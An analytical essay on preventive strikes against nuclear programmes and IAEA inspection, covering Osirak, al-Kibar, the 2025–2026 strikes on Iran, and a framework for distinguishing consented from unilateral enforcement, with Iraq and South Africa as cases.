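The usual test for striking first comes from an 1837 dispute between Britain and the United States. British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The UN Charter looks stricter still. Article 2(4) forbids force against another state's territory, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether the Charter leaves any room for the *Caroline* test.

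The strike on Osirak does not meet the test of imminence. Iraq had no bomb and no working reactor, and Israel attacked nearly eight months after the cabinet debate. Israel's defenders reply that nobody can safely wait until a nuclear attack is imminent, so a state may act at its last chance to prevent one. This argument is serious, especially for a small country that one or two bombs could devastate, but it would also have justified an attack on Israel. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that in 1967 Egypt had plans to destroy Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site. Israel has never put Dimona under safeguards, so its neighbours had less assurance about that reactor than Israel had about Osirak.

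Begin turned the argument into a standing policy. Under what became known as the Begin doctrine, Israel will not let its regional enemies acquire nuclear weapons and will use force if necessary. He justified it by saying that Saddam would have produced "three, four, five bombs" and that the Jewish people would have faced another Holocaust.

Other governments rejected this. On 19 June, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 487 (1981)*, with the United States voting in favour. The Council condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter, called on Israel to put its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, and said Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions. A memorandum in the University of Maryland's *Osirak Air Raid* collection helps explain why. Reagan had approved a plan to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment". The United States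 suspended a delivery of F-16s but resumed it within months. The IAEA's members suspended technical assistance to Israel.

The Council also called the strike a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's Director General, had made the same point two days after the attack, telling the Board of Governors that "it is the Agency's safeguards regime which has been attacked". Israel, which was outside the NPT, had decided that the agency's findings about Iraq, a party to the treaty, were not good enough, and had acted on its own judgement. If that became normal, accepting inspections would no longer protect a state from attack, and governments would have less reason to accept them.

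Gruemm also asked whether the Security Council would punish violations as effectively as inspectors detected them. That concern later proved justified in the case of North Korea.

### Did the strike delay an Iraqi bomb?

The bombs destroyed the reactor vessel and control room, but many underground components suffered little or no damage. In 1983 the CIA called the strike a significant setback but said it had probably not changed Iraq's long-term ambitions. It thought the French could rebuild the reactor in one to three years, but France eventually declined to do so.

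Saddam responded by organising a weapons programme. In September 1981 he brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, the leading nuclear physicist among the scientists he had imprisoned, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Jafar persuaded him not to leave the NPT. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he said, according to Reiter. Iraq then worked on enriching uranium at undeclared sites. The KGB taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their plants.

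Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The later figures match those in the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. David Kay, who had led inspections in Iraq, told the US Senate in October 1991 that about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers had worked on the programme, and estimates of its total value rose from $5 billion to about twice that. These figures are rough because they are investigators' estimates of a secret programme. The growth shows that Saddam had become much more committed, but enriching uranium from scratch also takes far more people than running a reactor bought from France, so some of the expansion was extra work that the strike forced on him.

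Reiter concludes that the strike did not substantially delay an Iraqi bomb and may have brought one closer. In his view, inspectors would probably have stopped Iraq from making plutonium at Osirak, whereas nobody was watching the enrichment programme. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which uses newer Iraqi sources, finds that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Although the programme was grossly inefficient, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years after the strike.

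Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about how far Iraq's pursuit of a bomb had gone before the strike. Reiter thinks Saddam already had a plan to make plutonium for a bomb, and that the strike led him to replace it with a larger and better-hidden one. Braut-Hegghammer thinks he had an ambition that the strike turned into a programme. In her account, the strike was more responsible for what followed, but also did more to slow it.

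Iraq's centrifuge work is the best evidence for how far it got. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge, equipment to make more, and plans for a secret plant with 1,000 centrifuges. Jafar expected the plant to be ready in 1993 or 1994. David Albright, a former inspector, estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995 and for three more each year from 1997.

### The case that it worked

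Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990 or when an American-led coalition drove it out in 1991. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, argues that the strike delayed Iraq's programme just long enough to prevent Saddam from ever getting one. A nuclear-armed Iraq might have deterred the coalition or used a bomb against Israel. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the war, thanked the Israeli pilots for making the war easier, and Bill Clinton later called the strike "a really good thing".

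Jeremy Tamsett gave this view its most careful defence in 2004. He argued that losing Osirak forced Iraq to abandon plutonium for uranium enrichment, which it never mastered. Enrichment also took money and scientists that Iraq could have used to build secret plutonium reactors. Iraq started designing one in 1985, but the project ended in about 1988, partly because it competed with enrichment for resources.

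Reiter has good answers to much of this. Tamsett assumed that Osirak could make 25 kg of plutonium a year, far above even the IAEA's maximum. The secret reactor never got beyond theoretical studies, and Iraq probably began it only because it had lost Osirak. Its designers planned to reuse parts from the ruins. Reiter also points out that by 1991 Iraqi scientists had not solved several problems involved in building any bomb, such as making the explosive lenses that compress its core. More plutonium would not have solved them, so Iraq would probably have had no weapon in 1991 even without the strike.

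But Pollack's argument does not depend on Osirak producing a bomb. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that the reactor was a training ground, destroying it deprived Iraq of experience as well as plutonium, and Iraq did end up on a slower route to a bomb. A delay of a few years can also matter a great deal because something else may happen in the meantime, as it did when Saddam invaded Kuwait.

It was luck that Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990, which led to the war and inspections that ended Iraq's programme. If he had waited another five years, people would probably remember the Osirak strike as the reason Iraq got the bomb. The coalition's bombers missed much of the enrichment programme because they did not know where it was, and inspectors had to find and dismantle the rest after the war. The Osirak strike had also made outsiders less watchful. In June 1983, nearly two years after Saddam had told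 the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar to build a weapon in secret, the CIA still saw no identifiable nuclear weapons programme in Iraq.

According to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021), the US State Department's intelligence branch warned that the strike might do more harm than good, and correctly predicted that Iraq would spend years trying to evade inspectors. In *Osirak Revisited*, the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis (2005) reduces the technical question to a choice between a plutonium reactor under safeguards and a hidden enrichment programme, and says he would rather face the reactor. On this evidence, Israel should have preferred the reactor too, unless it had strong reason to think that Saddam would soon have started a hidden programme anyway. Reiter concedes that successful inspections might eventually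 have pushed Saddam into one, but thinks that the attack hastened it.

Nobody can settle from Iraq's case alone how long the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb. That would require knowing when Iraq would have got one after the strike and when it would have got one without it, and the Gulf War prevented anyone from observing even the first date. Estimates of the second range from the mid-1980s, if Israel's fears were right, to perhaps never, if inspections had worked and Saddam had not pursued a bomb in secret. The witnesses are also unreliable. Scientists who worked for Saddam have reasons to say that they wanted no bomb until Israel attacked. Khidhir Hamza, who defected and wrote a memoir about the programme, has given different accounts of whether Iraq could have evaded inspection, and Saddam's son-in-law called him a professional liar.

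### Syria and the wider record

In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to hide the evidence from the IAEA, and is not known to have rebuilt the reactor. Few governments condemned the attack. The United States had declined to carry it out because George W. Bush feared "severe blowback" from bombing a sovereign country without warning.

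The strike on Syria's reactor is a stronger case for the use of force than Osirak. Syria had not declared the reactor, so there were no inspections for the attack to disrupt, and the reactor was better suited to making plutonium than Osirak was. Ramberg suggests that a strike can end a programme if the country lacks the scientific capacity to start again. Syria depended on North Korea, while Iraq had thousands of its own engineers and a large oil income. But Syria also fell into civil war in 2011, which would have made rebuilding very difficult even if its leaders had wanted to.

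Braut-Hegghammer proposes that the effect of an attack generally depends on how far a country's nuclear programme has advanced. A country that has only begun nuclear research may find it too expensive to start again. One that is partway to producing its own nuclear material may give up or rebuild, because rebuilding is expensive but the attack gives it a new reason to want a deterrent. A country that can already produce the material can recover quickly and may decide to build a bomb after all. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and two cases, Iraq and Syria, are too few to test it.

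In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) studied what makes attacks on nuclear facilities more likely, using data on every occasion between 1941 and 2000 when one state attacked another's facilities or seriously considered it. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter governments. They were influenced more by whether they expected the other state to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively once it had them. In a later survey, Fuhrmann added that a history of violent conflict increases fear of such behaviour, and that every non-nuclear state attacked had an undemocratic government. On this evidence, resolutions like 487 do little to restrain a government that believes its survival is at stake.

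The same two scholars also studied the effects of attacks on nuclear programmes in 16 cases from 1942 to 2007. Peacetime strikes delayed the programmes only modestly. Wartime raids were less effective, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were.

Sixteen attacks are less evidence than they seem, because the strikes on non-nuclear states in Fuhrmann's survey hit only four countries' programmes (Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria), some of them repeatedly. Attackers also choose their targets. Israel hit Osirak and al-Kibar partly because each was a single, exposed building on which the rest of the programme seemed to depend, so these cases provide little evidence of how strikes would affect a state with many buried sites.

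The attacks that delayed a nuclear programme came well before the target state was close to building a bomb, when the attacker's claim to self-defence was weakest. A government that waits until the threat is imminent has a better legal case, but by then the target state has usually learned enough to rebuild.

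## Strikes on an inspected state: Iran in 2025 and 2026

When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had thousands of centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Its programme was well past the stage at which earlier strikes had delayed a nuclear programme. Iran was also under IAEA inspection, and inspectors had measured nearly all of its most highly enriched uranium. Over the previous ten years, governments had tried negotiated limits, unusually intrusive inspections, sanctions and sabotage, so Iran is probably the best single case for comparing inspection with force.

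### The 2015 deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The NPT puts no ceiling on enrichment, so the deal added one. For 15 years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% uranium-235, which is enough for power reactors, and would hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium gas. For ten years, it would enrich with only about 5,000 of its oldest centrifuges. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol and let inspectors monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and asked the IAEA to verify Iran's commitments for as long as they lasted (text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

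The negotiators chose these numbers to lengthen Iran's breakout time, here meaning the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The Obama administration estimated that the deal lengthened it from two or three months to about a year. The deal also prevented any permanent member of the Security Council from vetoing the return of UN sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

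Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected that the limits would expire, and that the deal did nothing about Iran's missiles or the armed groups it supported abroad. The first objection is partly fair, because the breakout time would have started to shrink once Iran could install more centrifuges. But the American exit made it shrink years earlier. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then broke them one by one.

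In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors have not seen its centrifuge workshops since. That April Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, days after an explosion at its Natanz enrichment plant that it blamed on Israeli sabotage. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has produced a stock of uranium enriched to that level.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions in August 2025, which took effect in September. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the sanctions returned after the United States and Iran failed to agree on how to restore the deal. Six old resolutions, which Iran no longer accepts as valid, again require it to suspend all enrichment.

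### From the non-compliance finding to a second war

Most of the dates below come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to its Board of Governors.

- 12 June 2025. The Board found Iran in non-compliance, citing failures to cooperate since 2019.
- 13–24 June 2025. Israel attacked several nuclear facilities, and the United States bombed three on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors.
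- 2 July 2025. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.
- 9 September 2025. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites. By November, the IAEA (2025) reported, inspectors had visited many of the undamaged ones.
- 20 November 2025. The Board asked for detailed information on Iran's uranium and centrifuges. Iran terminated the Cairo agreement the same day.
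- 28 February 2026. The United States and Israel attacked again, two days after indirect talks in Geneva. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The IAEA stopped inspecting for a second time.
- June 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant at the start of the month. The United States then launched new strikes, and Iran fired on Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan, according to AP's *US launches new strikes on Iran, which fires back at Gulf states* (2026). About a week later the two governments signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war.
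- 9 September 2026. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council.

Israel said it attacked in June 2025 because Iran was close to a bomb. American intelligence agencies had judged in March that Iran was not building one, so the attack was preventive, like the strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor. But Iran was much closer to a bomb than Iraq had been. In May the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could probably enrich enough uranium for a first bomb in less than a week.

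Governments tried several times to get the inspectors back. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the Cairo agreement covered the bombed sites too, but Iran had taken no steps to carry it out. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, attended the Geneva talks in February 2026 to advise on verification. After the June memorandum, he said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The only inspections since have been at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel and was never the main concern.

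The referral to the Security Council has not helped either. Russia and China voted against it and can veto any new sanctions, so Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the move as largely symbolic. When the Board last reported Iran, in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt some nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. Those measures are back in force, so the Council has fewer penalties left to threaten.

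### What the IAEA no longer knows

AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes a confidential report that the IAEA sent its members on 13 November 2026. Inspectors had still not entered any of the sites bombed in June 2025. They had also not verified Iran's highly enriched uranium since then, so they had missed about 17 of the usual monthly checks.

The agency also does not know where one of Iran's declared enrichment plants is, or whether it contains any nuclear material. Iran declared the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant on 12 June 2025, the day of the Board's finding, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but Israel attacked first. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan where Iran also stored enriched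 uranium. Satellite images show vehicles regularly coming and going at the tunnel entrance. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) suggests the agency is worried that Iran could be moving uranium towards the plant.

The table below gives the IAEA's estimate of Iran's enriched uranium gas on 13 June 2025. The last two columns are upper limits because they use the top of each enrichment range. The table counts the 20% material as low-enriched, so a significant quantity of it is 75 kg of uranium-235, not 25 kg.

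| Enriched up to | Uranium | Uranium-235 | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg | 0.6 |
| 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg | 4.0 |
| 20% | 184.1 kg | 37 kg | 0.5 |
| 60% | 440.9 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 |

Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 60% uranium before the attacks. It matters most, because a state that has reached 60% has already done nearly all the work of reaching weapons grade, which is about 90%. Engineers measure this work in separative work units:

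*W = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))*

P, T and F are the masses of product, waste and feed, and p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. One significant quantity of 90% uranium weighs about 28 kg. Making it from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, but making it from 60% uranium takes only about 62 units if the waste contains 20%. Each 28 kg would use about 49 kg of the 60% uranium, so the stock would be enough for nine significant quantities. Grossi has said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

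Iran's advanced IR-6 centrifuges each do roughly five units of enrichment work a year, so about 170 of them could produce one significant quantity in four weeks. Iran had nearly 22,000 centrifuges of all types before the strikes. Even if the strikes destroyed 99% of them, the remaining 220 or so could be enough, provided they included enough advanced ones and Iran could still reach the uranium. Iran would then have to turn the uranium gas into metal and build the rest of the weapon.

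### Why inspectors cannot get in

Iranian officials blame the attacks for the lack of access. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Esmaeil Baghaei, the foreign ministry's spokesman, said Iran had denied access because of American and Israeli aggression. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, said the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that he later argued that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect.

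Iran also fears what might happen to the information it gives inspectors. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran complained to the IAEA about the offer and asked that nobody disclose or misuse what the agency learns. In November, Iran said that talks on inspections could not resume while Trump kept threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, repeated that the IAEA must also condemn the attacks first. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Eslami called the suspension a wartime security measure that had nothing to do with secrecy.

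The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), their joint statement to the Board, they accept that safety concerns have affected inspections. But they cite the IAEA's view that no technical or safety reason now keeps inspectors out, and say that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. They also say that the Board waited more than a year to refer Iran to the Security Council to give Iran time to cooperate.

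The attacks interrupted inspections. On 27 February 2026, the day before the second war, the IAEA reported that Iran had given inspectors access to undamaged facilities, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The agency stopped that work when the bombing started. But the bombing cannot explain Iran's abandonment of the Additional Protocol, which came more than four years before the first attack, or its disputes with inspectors over undeclared material, which are older still.

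Iran's demand for a condemnation is also weaker than it sounds. Grossi did not issue the formal condemnation of Israel or the United States that Iran wanted, but on the first day of the attacks he told the Board that nuclear facilities must never be attacked. He also quoted an IAEA resolution that calls an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of the UN Charter.

Iran's worry about information is harder to dismiss. If it told inspectors where its surviving uranium was, the IAEA would report on it to a Board that includes the United States, and journalists often obtain the agency's confidential reports. Even an honest government might hesitate to give the location to an organisation whose most powerful member had bombed its country twice and was threatening to do so again. Britain, France and Germany are in a somewhat better position to complain because, according to the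 UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and UNSC resolutions in Iran* (2026), they did not take part in the 2026 strikes.

Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of its intentions, because a government might hide uranium either to protect it from airstrikes or to build a weapon. Hiding it before the attacks would have been much stronger evidence, because Iran had less innocent reason to do so then. American threats may pressure Iran to accept a deal, but they also support its stated reason for keeping inspectors out.

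### Did the strikes work?

Defenders of the strikes can point out that inspectors measured and reported Iran's growing stock of uranium enriched to 60%, but had no power to stop the build-up. Bombing did stop enrichment at Iran's main plants. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, Reuters, 2026) reports that the June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. In September 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the attacks had disabled nearly 22,000 centrifuges and concluded that Iran had "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants (quoted in Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025).

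A leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later put it at one to two years. Iranian officials said in late 2025 that the damage had stopped them from enriching. Unless Iran has resumed in secret, it has now gone nearly 18 months without enriching. That is longer than the lower estimate, although the second war presumably contributed. Trump still says that bombing Iran was necessary and that he would "do it again".

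Critics reply that the strikes achieved this delay but left inspectors not knowing where the uranium is. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% probably survived the June 2025 attacks. Before the attacks, inspectors would probably have noticed within weeks if much of it had gone missing, but now Iran could move it without their knowing. Inspectors have also had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since 2021, so they cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has outside the bombed plants. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* names the tunnels under Pickaxe Mountain as a place where Iran could rebuild.

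Intelligence agencies may know much more than the inspectors. Satellites can watch tunnel entrances, and Israel has repeatedly located Iranian commanders and nuclear scientists well enough to kill them. Secretly enriching the remaining uranium would therefore be risky for Iran. But neither intelligence nor satellite pictures can replace weighing the containers, and other governments cannot easily check what American or Israeli agencies tell them.

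The 2015 deal was a stronger alternative to bombing than inspection alone, which did not stop Iran from accumulating 60% uranium. Under the deal, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia at the end of 2015. It could keep only 300 kg of enriched uranium gas, which held about 7 kg of uranium-235, a tenth of a significant quantity. After two bombing campaigns, Iran may still have more than ten significant quantities. The strikes did far more damage to Iran's centrifuges, but the deal removed the material that would have made a few remaining centrifuges dangerous. The deal's main weakness was that it lasted only as long as both Iran and the United States wanted it to.

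The strikes have also been hard to bring to an end. The United States and Israel resumed the war eight months after the first campaign, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers. The US vice-president, JD Vance, blamed the war for his party's losses in the November 2026 midterm elections. *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reports that on 8 November Trump called new attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in talks. Four days later he said the United States did not need a deal. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump threatens new Iran strikes in 2027 if nuclear talks fail* reports that he has also threatened new strikes.

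Iran is the kind of advanced country that Braut-Hegghammer thought might respond to an attack by deciding to build a bomb, but there is no public proof that it has made that decision. It also remains in the NPT. Members of its parliament began preparing a withdrawal bill during the June 2025 attacks, but in November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that it would resume full safeguards when legal and practical conditions allowed. Iran has little reason to leave the treaty for now. It already keeps inspectors away from its most sensitive sites, and giving the three months' notice required for withdrawal would give the United States and Israel a new argument for bombing those sites.

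## What separates consented from unilateral enforcement

Iran had accepted inspection by treaty, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites anyway. Few cases are that clear. Most enforcement mixes agreement with pressure, as when a government joins a treaty because a powerful ally insists, the Security Council sends inspectors to a country that has just lost a war, or exporters refuse to sell reactors to buyers they distrust. To be useful, a definition of consented and unilateral enforcement has to cover these mixed cases as well as the clear ones.

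Enforcement is consented insofar as it stays within what the constrained party agreed to beforehand. It is unilateral if the enforcer goes beyond that agreement on its own authority. By this definition, even a large coalition can act unilaterally. Enforcement that the Security Council orders against the constrained party's wishes is neither consented nor unilateral.

### Six tests

1. Did the constrained party accept the rule beforehand? It has to be the rule that the enforcer is actually applying. Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons, but Israel bombed Osirak to enforce a stricter rule of its own, that Iraq must not have such a reactor at all.
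2. Does the rule bind the enforcer too? If so, the enforcer has a selfish reason to keep it reasonable.
3. Who decides that a breach has occurred? An enforcer that judges the case itself may be mistaken, or may want to find a breach.
4. Who authorises the response? This is often a different body, as with the IAEA's Board and the Security Council.
5. Are the means access, denial of supplies, or destruction? Inspectors need access, which the constrained party can refuse. Suppliers can withhold goods without its cooperation, but it keeps whatever it already has. Destruction takes that away too.
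6. Can the constrained party leave, and at what cost? If it can't, everything rests on consent given once, perhaps by a government that lost power long ago.

Only the first test is directly about consent, while the rest are about how far the constrained party's agreement controls what happens to it later. A state could freely accept a rule and still have an enemy decide what the rule means, whether anyone has broken it and what to bomb.

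### Rule, verification and punishment

A party can agree to a rule without agreeing to checks on whether it keeps the rule, and it can agree to both without agreeing to be punished for breaking it. If a tenant promises not to keep a dog and lets the landlord inspect the flat twice a year, that doesn't entitle the neighbours to break in and kill a dog they find there.

NPT members without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to let the IAEA verify this. But the treaty contains no penalties, and the IAEA can impose only light ones. These states consented to heavier penalties by joining the UN. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and Chapter VII lets the Council impose sanctions or authorise force when it finds a threat to peace. Nearly every state has therefore agreed in advance that the Council may punish it for pursuing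 nuclear weapons, but none has agreed that Israel or the United States may do so alone. Both may use force in self-defence, but that right doesn't depend on the consent of the state that attacks them.

Consent through the UN Charter is weak. States gave it when they joined the UN, with little idea of how the Security Council would use it, and the five permanent members can veto any action against themselves. Leaving is hardly an option, since the Charter has no withdrawal clause and the only member ever to leave, Indonesia in 1965, returned the next year. Still, a state that has accepted a known procedure can see who might punish it, argue its case there and seek support from a member with a veto, an opportunity Iraq did not have before the Osirak raid.

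### When pressure spoils consent

Two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980) deal with coercion. Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by threatening the state's representative personally. The usual example is Emil Hácha, the Czechoslovak president, whom Hitler and Göring bullied overnight in Berlin in March 1939 until he signed his country over to Germany.

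Article 52 makes a treaty void if it was secured by threatening or using force against the state itself, in breach of the UN Charter's principles. This is a fairly recent idea, as Rasmussen (2025) explains in *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars*. Before the First World War, lawyers treated coerced peace treaties as binding. The eighteenth-century jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui reasoned that if a defeated enemy could go back on its promises, the victor would have no reason to stop short of destroying it. That is still a good objection, but the drafters of Article 52 judged that letting aggressors keep what they extort would do more harm, because it would reward them for starting wars.

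In the article, "force" means only armed force. When 103 countries negotiated the convention in 1968 and 1969, the Soviet bloc and many developing countries wanted it to cover economic and political pressure as well, but most of the industrialised democracies objected. The countries compromised on a separate, non-binding declaration that condemned coercion by pressure "in any form, whether military, political, or economic", which the United Nations (1969) circulated to its members. American pressure on South Korea to ratify the NPT therefore didn't invalidate the ratification, since the United States never threatened to attack.

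The force must also be unlawful. As Rasmussen points out, a treaty isn't void on this ground if a state obtained it while defending itself or using force authorised by the Security Council. And the force must have caused the coerced state to agree. If that state would have signed anyway, the treaty is still valid.

Lawyers have begun to apply these conditions to a possible nuclear deal between the United States and Iran. In *Bombs for Bargains*, Heybatollah Najandimanesh (2026), who teaches international law in Tehran, argues that a peace treaty can be valid even if a defeated state signs it to avoid more fighting. But when a state attacks another unlawfully and offers to stop only if its victim signs particular terms, he argues, force has probably had a "decisive influence" on the victim's consent, even if other considerations played a part. He cites Donald Trump's reported statement that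 he would bomb Iran the day after it refused a deal.

An Iranian lawyer might be expected to reach this view, but he stops short of declaring any future deal void. The American legal website Just Security had published much the same warning when the second round of strikes was only a threat.

If they are right, bombing could weaken the limits it is meant to secure. A void treaty never has legal force, and Najandimanesh argues that the victim can't make it valid by accepting it later. A future Iranian government could then say that Iran had never been bound. Under the convention, it could also ask the United States to restore the situation before the treaty as far as possible, although nobody expects the United States to return enriched uranium. The Security Council might be able to make such a deal valid by approving it. Rasmussen thinks the Council has this power but admits that the point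 is controversial.

Article 52 is a poor guide to how freely a state agreed, because its test depends largely on whether the force was lawful. Iraq in 1991 had as little choice as any state since the Second World War, but its acceptance of inspections was legally valid.

### Inspections imposed on Iraq

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the terms for ending the Gulf War. Twelve members voted for it in April, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. The Council decided that Iraq "shall unconditionally accept" the destruction or removal of its chemical and biological weapons and of all missiles with a range over 150 km. Iraq also had to declare its nuclear weapons work within 15 days and hand over all its weapon-usable nuclear material to the IAEA. This was stricter than the NPT, which Iraq had joined and which doesn't forbid states to own such material. A new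 Special Commission could choose additional sites to inspect, whether or not Iraq had declared them.

The formal ceasefire would begin only when Iraq notified the UN that it accepted Security Council Resolution 687. Iraq did so within days, complaining that it had no choice. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids treaties procured by unlawful force, but it did not help Iraq, because the Council had authorised the coalition's war. Iraq would have had to disarm even if it had not accepted, because UN members are bound to carry out the Council's decisions.

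These inspections achieved more than the Osirak strike or ordinary safeguards had. Iraq obstructed them from the beginning, and in September 1991 it trapped a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days to stop them leaving with documents. The inspectors still uncovered the enrichment programme, supervised the destruction of its equipment and removed the last of Iraq's weapon-usable nuclear material by early 1994.

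The ban on Iraqi exports would end only once the Security Council agreed that Iraq had done everything required, so any permanent member could keep it in place. American officials said openly that they wanted sanctions to last as long as Saddam Hussein was in power, which gave him little reason to think that full compliance would end them.

The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and returned in late 2002. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded that month anyway. They argued that Iraq's breaches had revived the UN Security Council's 1990 authorisation to use force, but most of the Council rejected this reading. Investigators later concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

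Iraq was under the same resolution from 1991 to 2003, but the Security Council decided what should happen to it in 1991, while two governments made that decision in 2003. The tests therefore have to be applied to each act of enforcement, because a single label for all twelve years would be wrong for some of those acts.

### South Africa's disarmament

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six complete devices and parts of a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in February 1990, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). Technicians melted down the uranium cores in secret. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and accepted comprehensive safeguards that September, but did not disclose the bombs until March 1993. Officials had destroyed most of the classified documents by the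 day before the announcement.

Inspectors therefore had to verify the disarmament after it had happened. They made 22 trips to South Africa in under two years and compared the uranium that had entered its enrichment plants with what had come out. At first the figures didn't match. Waldo Stumpf, who had chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, explained why in a conference talk (Stumpf, 1995). The pilot plant's waste filled more than 270 cylinders and contained far more uranium-235 than the bombs did. Nobody had measured the waste carefully because it was worth so little, and a small error in measuring it could have concealed a good deal of bomb material.

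The IAEA's team went through thousands of operating records before concluding that the pilot plant's declared output was consistent with what the plant could have made. It also visited sites that weren't on the government's list, and inspectors watched workers use sand and concrete to plug two shafts dug for nuclear tests.

South Africa gave the inspectors more than its safeguards agreement required, including a standing invitation to go "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason". It could be this open because it no longer wanted the bombs. In Stumpf's account, the government had built them because it was isolated and feared Soviet-backed forces, including as many as 50,000 Cuban soldiers in Angola. When that threat faded, the bombs became a liability. Many outsiders suspect that the white government also didn't want to leave them to its successors.

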